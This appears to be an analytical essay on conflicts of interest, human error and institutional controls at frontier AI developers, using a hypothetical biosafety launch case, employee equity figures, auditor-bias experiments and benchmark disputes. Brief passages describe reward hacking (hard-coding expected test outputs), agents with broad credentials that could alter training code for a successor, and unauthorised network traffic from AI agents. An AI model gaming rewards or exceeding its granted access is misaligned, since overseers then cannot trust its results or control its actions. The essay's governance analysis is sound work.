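# Conflicts of Interest, Human Error and Institutional Controls in AI Development

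## How an AI model is built and who decides at each step

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, unlike ordinary software, which follows instructions that programmers write by hand. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, called frontier models. Staff at these companies choose the data, set the aims of training, run the safety tests and decide when the public gets access. Many of them own shares in the company. They can make mistakes, and their financial interests, careers, rivalries and convictions can influence their decisions.

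Medicine, banking and accounting have dealt with conflicts of interest and human error for much longer than the AI industry has, and most of the controls that people now propose for AI companies come from those fields. In September 2026, after a series of security incidents at leading laboratories, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to letting outside evaluators work inside them.

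### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development pipeline, the process of making an AI system, into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. The stages overlap, and developers often return to an earlier one. Testing happens at several points, and a company's staff often use a model before anyone outside can.

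Research teams and data workers first collect text, code, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and write filters to take out private, copyrighted or dangerous content. The people who make these decisions are mostly engineers well below board level. A mistake in this routine-looking work can distort later safety tests. If an engineer forgets to remove a public set of exam questions that the safety team later uses as a test, the model may score well because it remembers them. Researchers call this data contamination, and nobody can spot it from the score alone.

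In pre-training, the model, a network of adjustable numbers called weights, processes billions or trillions of examples. Each time it makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Senior managers must approve spending on that scale, and the budget they set also determines the schedule. A bad decision at this stage can be as ordinary as promising investors a launch date before the run has finished. If the run then takes three weeks longer than planned, the time for safety testing is the easiest thing to cut.

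Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

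Whoever writes the scoring rule determines what the model gets good at, which may not be what they intended. For example, a rule might give a program 1 if it passes all ten of its tests and 0 otherwise. A program that merely contains the ten expected outputs would then score the same as one that solves the problem. Training reinforces both equally, and the researcher who chose the rule sees the average reward rise either way. Researchers on the training team usually choose the rule, and few executives ever read it.

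Engineers then combine the model with filters, web access and other tools, and testers examine what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Companies document this step more than any other. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical area, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help towards creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to putting strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. At Critical, safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI must halt further development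 until it has specified those safeguards.

Testers decide which tests to run and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. Their classic error is to treat one low score as the limit of those abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools may later reveal more.

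A company's own staff often use a model before it is released to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using highly capable models to automate AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. Such a model may work in the production environment, meaning the live systems on which the company trains models, does its daily work and serves customers, rather than in test copies that staff can wipe and rebuild. For example, a manager might give an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) the same passwords as a human engineer because setting up narrower access would take a week. The agent could then change the code that will be used to train its successor.

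Outsiders know very little about who makes decisions of this sort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suggest that internal governance of these decisions may be largely absent. That could be right, but outsiders can't easily tell a missing procedure from a confidential one. OpenAI does have a written rule for one part of the problem. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, staff can use it on a large scale only with safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour.

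The release decision is better documented, at least at OpenAI. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to go ahead. Top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that this committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Other companies publish less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for its account of governance, because the company described a process involving "senior decision-makers" but gave too little detail about which bodies they sit on. If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them after a wrong decision, and users can remove the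 safeguards more easily.

After release, staff monitor user reports and automatic detectors for misuse and faults, and they update the system as problems appear. Someone on an operations or security team decides which alerts count as incidents. If that person classifies a cluster of strange requests as minor, it may never reach anyone authorized to switch off a feature.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, although it gets most of the public attention. Long before release, staff have decided which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A board that reviews only the release sees the model after other people have already fixed its main properties.

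### Controls on people, safeguards on models

An institutional control is a rule, role or record that constrains the people who build a system. A technical safeguard constrains the model.

OpenAI used both technical safeguards and institutional controls in the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that staff trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. By the company's own figures, the model refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff also built classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop unauthorised activity. Both measures are technical safeguards. OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks and held back one large training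 run until August 28, when new security requirements were in place. The pause was an institutional control. It did not itself change the model's behaviour, and it worked because someone had the authority to stop other people's work.

Some controls are harder to classify. OpenAI protects model weights partly by requiring more than one person to approve access, so that no employee can get at them alone. Software enforces this rule, but it is an institutional control because it binds staff. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct from September 2026 resembles an institutional control because it is a written document with a period for public comment, but its rule that models must never resist correction or shutdown governs how models behave. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with the rule but note that it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it.

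Their definition of institutional control is stricter than the one above, requiring identifiable people who have the information, authority, independence and time to use the available technical means. This seems a useful test for any control that exists on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, they had the data but lacked the information they needed to act on it. Outside evaluators often lack authority, since they can inspect and warn but the company decides whether to stop.

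The idea of treating these controls as a separate category is a few years old. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) sorted the ways of checking an AI developer's claims into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. They defined institutional mechanisms as those that "shape or clarify the incentives of the people involved in AI development", make those people's behaviour more transparent, or let others hold them accountable. They called these mechanisms foundational because people are ultimately responsible for AI development. They proposed outside audits, exercises in which a team attacks its own organisation's systems to find flaws, rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incident reports.

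They wrote mainly about how a company can prove its claims to others. A year later, Cihon, Schuett and Baum identified nine groups that can change what a company does, including workers, investors and the media. In its summary of their paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes that management can often be especially influential. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) gives protections against conflicts of interest their own category under governance, apart from technical and security measures.

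### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors sort controls by when they act. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) rulebook for federal agencies, distinguishes preventive controls, which aim to avoid an unintended event, from detective controls, which aim to discover it afterwards in time to correct it. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) counts corrective controls, which fix the problem and its root cause so that it doesn't come back, as a separate type. The difference is mostly in labels, because GAO treats correction as part of what makes detection effective.

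In an AI company, a rule that requires a second person's approval to copy a model's weights is a preventive control. A weekly check of every training run on the company's chips against the list of approved runs is a detective control, because it finds unapproved runs after they have started. If the check finds one and shows that a former contractor's account could still start jobs, closing the account and changing the procedure for departing contractors are corrective controls.

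GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. Where a preventive control would work better but isn't possible, managers should make detective controls stronger and faster. AI developers have another reason to put prevention first, because detection helps only while somebody can still limit the damage, and that is no longer possible after an open release of weights. However, preventive controls such as approvals take time, and people with a deadline can get into the habit of signing without reading.

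### The launch case

A hypothetical company plans to launch a model in ten days. Its safety framework has a threshold, much like OpenAI's High level in biology, that a model crosses if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The company's rules count a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting as evidence that the model is under the threshold. The model scores 57% on the first run and 63% on a second run with better prompts. Of five outside biologists who read the model's answers, two think a novice would get real help and three don't.

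If the model is over the threshold, the company needs stronger safeguards, which will take six weeks and make it miss the launch. The head of biological testing has to write the finding. She is competent and well regarded, and she owns company shares worth several times her salary.

The people and numbers are invented, but the ambiguity is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on "a holistic judgment", and warns that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. When it could not rule this out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed the threshold. That policy is sensible and would help here, but the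 head of testing would still have to judge whether a 63% and two worried biologists out of five mean that she can't rule the threshold out.

Now suppose she writes "threshold not reached", and she is wrong. There are at least three ways this could have come about.

Her shares, or her loyalty to colleagues who have worked towards the launch for a year, may have made the three reassuring biologists seem more convincing than the two worried ones, perhaps without her noticing. This is the risk from a competing interest, a stake in something other than accuracy that could bias her judgement. Or a script may have copied the first score into the field for the second, so that she saw 57% twice, which would be an honest mistake. Or she may have known that the model was over the line and deleted the second run. That would be deliberate abuse by an insider, someone who misuses the access that her job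 gives her.

Money could be the motive for the deletion too, so motive alone doesn't separate these cases. If she knew that the finding was wrong, it is abuse. If she didn't know, and would have written the same thing with nothing at stake, it is a mistake. If she didn't know, but would have written something different with nothing at stake, her conflict of interest caused the error. Some cases will be mixed. For example, a tired employee with a lot of shares may not double-check a number that she was hoping to see.

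These problems need different remedies. The company can guard against the faulty script with checklists, automatic comparisons and a repeat of the test by somebody else. A repeat does much less about the bias that owning shares can create. If the colleague who repeats the test also owns shares, he has the same reason to read ambiguous answers favorably. The company has to change who decides, or what that person stands to gain. None of these measures would stop someone who is willing to delete results, and who may not own any shares. To stop that person, the company needs limits on access, logs that she can't edit, and real penalties.

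Punishing honest mistakes as if they were abuse can make things worse, because staff who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory and nobody may punish them for it.

GAO lists biased judgement, human error, management override and collusion separately among the reasons why internal control can never give absolute assurance. Dividing a task between several people makes it harder for one of them to abuse it, but two of them can get around the division by working together. If the head of testing reported that a model had crossed the threshold and the chief executive launched it anyway, that would be override rather than collusion.

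In that story, others could at least read the written finding. In the other three, the launch form reads the same, and an investigator could tell them apart only with both test runs, the biologists' notes, the access logs and a record of who owned what. The company would need to have started keeping all of these before anyone suspected a problem.

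## What a developer conflict of interest is

The head of testing in the launch case has a conflict of interest because her job is to judge accurately whether the model has crossed the threshold, and she owns shares that would probably lose value if she decided that it had. The conflict exists regardless of what influenced her finding or whether it turns out to be right.

The standard definition comes from medical ethics. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set it out for doctors and medical researchers in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adapted the definition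 so that it requires only circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, not proof of how often the influence occurs (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

The primary interest is the aim that the judgement is supposed to serve. For a doctor it may be a patient's health, and for the head of testing it is an accurate assessment of the risk. A secondary interest is anything else the person wants that could interfere with that aim, such as money, promotion, credit for a discovery or a favour to a colleague. Most secondary interests, such as wanting your employer to do well, are respectable, and the committee objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. It sets no numerical threshold for "undue" influence and treats the question as a matter of judgement that depends on the context.

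Conflict-of-interest rules mostly deal with money because it is easier to measure than ambition, and therefore easier to regulate fairly. The committee doesn't think money corrupts people more than ambition does.

### Judging the situation instead of the person

A charge of conflict of interest concerns a person's circumstances, so it can be correct even if, as people often reply, they would never let money sway them. Outsiders can rarely establish motives anyway, because they would have to examine hundreds of small decisions and much of the person's private life.

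Another reply is "judge my work, not my finances", which the committee rejects for several reasons. Most people affected by an expert's decision can't assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions also have plausible reasons on each side. The head of testing could defend either finding from her mixed results, so a reader could learn little from her written reasons about whether the shares had affected her finding.

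The committee also dislikes the phrase "perceived conflict", because it implies that a conflict becomes real only when somebody gives in to it. It worries that a loose rule against bad appearances would let uninformed critics accuse people who have acted properly.

Several other problems look like conflicts of interest but need different treatment. Bias is an actual distortion of judgement, often unrelated to anyone's interests. A tester who always trusts the most recent run is biased but has no conflict of interest. Corruption requires intent, as when a sales manager pays a tester to write "threshold not reached" and both know what they are trading. Once a gift has distorted someone's judgement, the committee regards the case as a different offence, such as misconduct or a kickback, which calls for different procedures.

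Honest disagreement can look like a conflict of interest from outside. If none of the five biologists has a stake in the launch, they probably disagree because the question is hard. A stricter rule on share ownership wouldn't settle it, though better tests might.

A company's success can also harm outsiders even when no one misjudges anything. Suppose a developer correctly finds that a new translation model is below every threshold in its safety framework, releases it, and thousands of translators lose their work. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. An outside check on the safety tests would not address it, though taxes or legal liability might. Dangerous models can raise the same problem, because a company can estimate a risk correctly and still accept it when other people would bear most of the damage.

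### Individuals and institutions

An organisation can also have a conflict of interest. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) applies the term when an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, put its primary interests at risk. If the head of testing sells all her shares, her personal financial conflict shrinks, but her budget and her manager's bonus may still depend on the launch.

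An institution's conflicts are harder to review from inside than an individual's. A university can send a professor's consulting contract to an official who gains nothing from it. But if the university itself stands to gain, the reviewing officials' jobs and reputations may depend on its financial health. In a survey of US medical schools that the committee cites, only 38% of those that answered had a policy on the institution's own financial interests, and another 37% were developing one. The figures date from 2008 and don't cover AI companies, but they show that many medical schools still had no such policy fifteen years after Thompson's article.

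A further complication at a company is that making money is part of its directors' job. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI. The medical committee would probably call a clash between these a conflict of obligation, meaning that two duties compete and neither clearly comes first. The directors therefore have some duty to consider the share price, but the head of testing doesn't, because weighing shareholder value against the biologists' answers isn't her job.

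### What people in AI laboratories stand to gain

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, according to CNBC figures in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold more than $1 million, but it assumed a lower company valuation and counted only vested equity, which employees have already earned the right to keep. Both estimates come from models because the company didn't disclose what individuals hold.

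The rules on selling shares also affect the financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. An employee who has to make an awkward safety finding shortly before those results could lower the value of shares they will soon be able to sell. The co-founders face limits on sales for up to a year, although *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026) cites CNBC as reporting that they had cashed in nearly $2 billion between them.

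Other companies have also gone public or are expected to. SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed in June. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its listing is now expected next year. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to want no bad news for a few months.

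Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough to create pressures. The company took in $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a six-week delay to one model wouldn't threaten it. A long pause might, since paying the later bills depends on sales continuing to grow.

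Scientists also want credit for being first. A team that expects a rival to publish the same result next month has a reason to see another round of safety testing as excessive, even if no member owns shares in the company. Credit is hard to regulate because researchers can't sell it or put it in a trust, as they can with shares.

Rivalry between companies works in a similar way. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as racing against one another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as claiming in its filing that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If he is right, the company has a commercial stake in the kind of internal deployment that outsiders find hardest to monitor.

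Loyalty can be strong too. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Fan and Nguyen report that the signatories accused the board of incompetence. They may have been right, and they may also have been protecting their friends or their shares. Readers can't tell from the letter why they signed, and perhaps some signatories couldn't tell either.

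The last item is the belief that one's own company ought to lead. Many people join a laboratory because they think powerful AI is coming anyway and their employer will handle it better than the others. In a chapter on clinical guidelines, the National Academies list intellectual preconceptions and previously stated positions among the potential sources of bias. This belief seems to fit that description, especially when someone has built a career on it.

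### Five hard cases

Conflicts vary in severity, which the committee judges, as Thompson did, by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the person has a lot of discretion. The possible harm is more serious when the primary interest is important, the consequences would affect many people, and the person is not accountable to anyone independent.

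The head of testing scores high on nearly all of these factors. Her shares are worth several times her salary, she has worked at the company for a while, and the ambiguous results leave the finding almost entirely to her. A wrong answer could help someone build a biological weapon. If the only people who review her report also own shares, accountability is weak as well. If the model had scored 20% on both runs and none of the five biologists had been worried, her conflict would be much milder even with the same shares, because she would have little left to decide.

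A founder may sincerely believe that racing ahead is safest because less careful companies would otherwise get there first. This is partly an ordinary disagreement, which other people can answer with evidence. But the belief also protects his wealth, his control of the company and his place in history, so he has little reason to re-examine it. Giving money away only partly solves this problem. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That greatly reduces what they can spend on themselves, but the remaining 20% is still a fortune, and a higher share price also makes the gift larger.

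Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He may well mean it. His call in September for the whole industry to slow down is some evidence that he does, though a general slowdown hurts a company less than slowing down alone. But sincerity does not make the conflict less severe on either measure, because a founder has more discretion than anyone else in the company, his decisions have the widest effects, and few people can overrule him. I expect a sincere founder to be harder to correct than a cynical one, since he doesn't feel that he is giving anything up.

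A safety researcher with unvested shares has a different conflict of interest, because she has a financial reason to avoid a quarrel that might cost her the job. Companies usually hand over equity in instalments, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. Anthropic's option holders had about $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, so some $46 billion still depended on staying. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive notes that very few employees leave and that they understand what they would give up. The most likely result is that a researcher with a worry never writes it down.

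The advantage of unvested shares over shares she could sell tomorrow is that they give her a stake in how the company is doing in three years' time. How severe her conflict is depends mostly on her role. Her silence may not matter much if four colleagues see the same data, but it could matter as much as the head of testing's finding if she is the only person who has noticed a fault.

The academic is usually a milder case. A professor might publish a study of a laboratory's safety tests while her research group gets half its budget from that laboratory. The money pays for students and computers, which the National Academies regard as less worrying than personal income, particularly if the university oversees it. Other researchers can also criticise her methods in print. But funding that comes up for renewal every year creates a longer and closer relationship than a single grant. Her discretion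 begins with the choice of question, and a reviewer can't object to a study she decided not to do. Her accountability is also weaker if the laboratory gives nobody else the access needed to repeat the work.

Finally, a regulator may hope to work for a laboratory one day. The OECD's *Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector* defines a conflict as covering private interests that could improperly influence an official's duties, and Transparency International's *Topic Guide Conflicts of Interest* includes attempts to please possible future employers, so a conflict can exist without a job offer. The value of the interest is uncertain, though, and someone who joins Anthropic now won't get options at the 52 cents that early employees paid on average. A reputation for toughness might even make an official more attractive to hire. The case is serious because one lenient rule applies to every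 company at once. The conflict is slight for a junior official who drafts a paragraph that three others review, but severe for an official who alone decides whether to open an investigation.

### The argument for independent checks

People who want outsiders to check AI developers usually rely on an argument with five premises:

1. Developers hold strong secondary interests.
2. These interests alter their judgement.
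3. The people who hold them can't reliably notice or correct the effect.
4. An independent checker can.
5. Neither the company nor some other interest captures the checker in turn.

If all five premises are true, developers shouldn't have the last word on their own consequential risk judgements. The argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. The third premise matters most for honest people. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* points out that unintentional bias can be a greater threat than deliberate misconduct because the people affected by it don't know about it. The argument is much weaker if any premise is false. If the fifth is false, for example, the company only gets a second opinion with the same bias. Experiments on biased judgement are relevant to the second and third premises, while the fourth and fifth depend on who the checkers are and what they can see.

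The first premise seems well supported for Anthropic, where the sums are public and very large. There is less evidence for other laboratories, though a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that pays its staff partly in shares will create similar interests.

For a particular decision, the size of a holding matters less than how much the decision could change its value. If a six-week delay lowered the share price by 1%, an employee with $44 million in shares would lose $440,000 on paper. Someone who is already rich may also care less about the next million than a colleague who is hoping to buy a first flat. And many shareholders make no decisions about safety. In 2024, Anthropic advertised equity for an administrative post that involved managing calendars and expense claims. Whoever took it may now be wealthy, but the job offers little influence over safety decisions, such as how to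 interpret a biology test. The premise is therefore strongest for people who have both a large stake and real discretion, a group small enough for a company to list by name.

One objection is that disasters hurt developers too. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a rogue model could cost investors money, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. On this view, shareholders should want accurate safety findings, and owning shares would make the head of testing more careful.

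For some failures this is right. If a model leaks customers' data, the harm to the company is quick and visible. Rare, enormous harms are different. Suppose the head of testing owns $2 million in shares, a launch on time would raise their value by 5%, and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that makes them worthless. On average, she would be about $79,000 better off if the company launched. She would gain on average at any chance of disaster below about 4.8%, yet most people would find even a 1% risk appalling if the disaster were a biological attack. Her financial loss is limited to the value of her shares, even if the disaster kills people, and she may have sold some of them before anything goes wrong.

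The other objection is that everyone has interests. An outside evaluator wants to be hired again, a critic may have built a reputation on warnings, and a civil servant wants to avoid trouble. This rules out any plan that depends on finding disinterested people. It is a weaker objection to a plan to reduce the most severe conflicts, because a $100 million shareholding is more likely to affect a decision than a consultant's hope of another contract. Companies can also remove some interests. Anthropic gives no equity or share of profits to the members of the trust that elects most of its directors, according to its announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment to the trust.

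A checker's interests can also be useful if they oppose the developer's. An evaluator who made his name by finding dangers may be inclined to agree with the two worried biologists, while a shareholder would be inclined to disagree. If both have to write down their reasons from the same data, the board can at least see where they differ and order another test on that point.

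## Whether conflicts bend judgement, and what disclosure and recusal achieve

The argument for independent checks relies on the assumptions that developers' interests change their judgement and that developers can't reliably notice or correct the change. Psychologists have tested both assumptions on auditors, who are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict has compromised them.

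### Auditors and hired agents

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors the same five written cases, in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who might put money into it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor. If the role made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred.

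The question was whether the accounts complied with the rules, and the answer shouldn't depend on who is asking, even if an investor's adviser might reasonably be more cautious than an auditor. The effect appeared even though nobody met a client or earned anything by approving the accounts. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but Moore and colleagues report that difference as statistically insignificant. The p-value they print (0.081) doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which implies a value just under 0.05, so the valuations are weak evidence either way.

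Their second experiment put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of that figure, so a biased answer could only cost them money at this point. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

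The agents recognised that their role had biased them, rating the effect at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. The professors could have been wrong too, but that wouldn't explain the gap of nearly $8 million between the two groups of agents, who had read the same pages.

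Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for further business from the client. Pay had no significant effect on the private valuations. In a third experiment, all the agents got a fixed fee, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million, against $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Fifty-seven percent of the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were.

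These results support the claims that taking somebody's side changes what people believe and that people underestimate how much. They support the claim about money much less. The experiments found no effect of pay, but each had only 56 agents, who stood to gain a few dollars, so they are weak evidence about an employee with $44 million in shares. Moore and colleagues suggest that money may change beliefs less because it gives people an obvious explanation for their own behaviour. Someone who argued for a client out of loyalty needs another explanation, and may come to believe the argument. If they are right, working alongside the launch team for a year could bias the head of testing even if she owned no shares.

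### Who pays for the drug trial

Medicine has evidence from real decisions with a lot of money at stake. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship affected those results.

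Companies may simply sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to believe in. Bad methods don't seem to explain the difference, because sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and were more likely to properly keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

The review also found that written conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain by sponsors having better drugs, because a drug that works should improve the results and the conclusions together. The finding comes from only six papers, but it is the closest the review gets to showing that sponsorship affects how researchers interpret their own data.

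Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, as calling the review "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong for a comparison of studies whose funding was not assigned at random. The article also lists where a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, and a reviewer who checked only the randomisation and record-keeping would find nothing wrong. Similarly, an AI company could run a dangerous-capability test flawlessly but use prompts that were unlikely to elicit the capability.

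### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI has no review like Cochrane's, only a handful of disputes about benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. A high score can help a company win customers and hire engineers.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates a score for each model from these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and could keep all but the best score private. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

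Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Each score reflects the model's real quality plus some luck in who voted. If a company tests several variants and publishes the highest score, it tends to publish the luckiest one. If luck moved scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and models from four other companies or laboratories scored in between.

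LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that those two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it also means that a model can pass four rivals by luck alone. LMArena added that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It rejected the paper's simulated gains because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores themselves. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for those gains, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new people voted on the released model. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark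 the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

Fresh votes should remove most of the luck, but they don't show how the other 26 variants did. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first public reply skipped this point. The testing may have been innocent, since teams usually finish with several candidate models and need some way to choose between them. The counts alone can't show what Meta wanted, but there is better evidence of motive from inside the company. Meta denied boosting Llama 4's scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

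The critics had an interest too. Several worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they said so in the paper.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI assembled FrontierMath from unpublished mathematics problems so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, when the previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until the day of the announcement.

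Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role in stages. It first added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", The Decoder reports. According to a post cited in the same article, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems still didn't know about OpenAI's role after the announcement. It was only after a contractor complained publicly that Epoch explained that OpenAI also had access to much of the data. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

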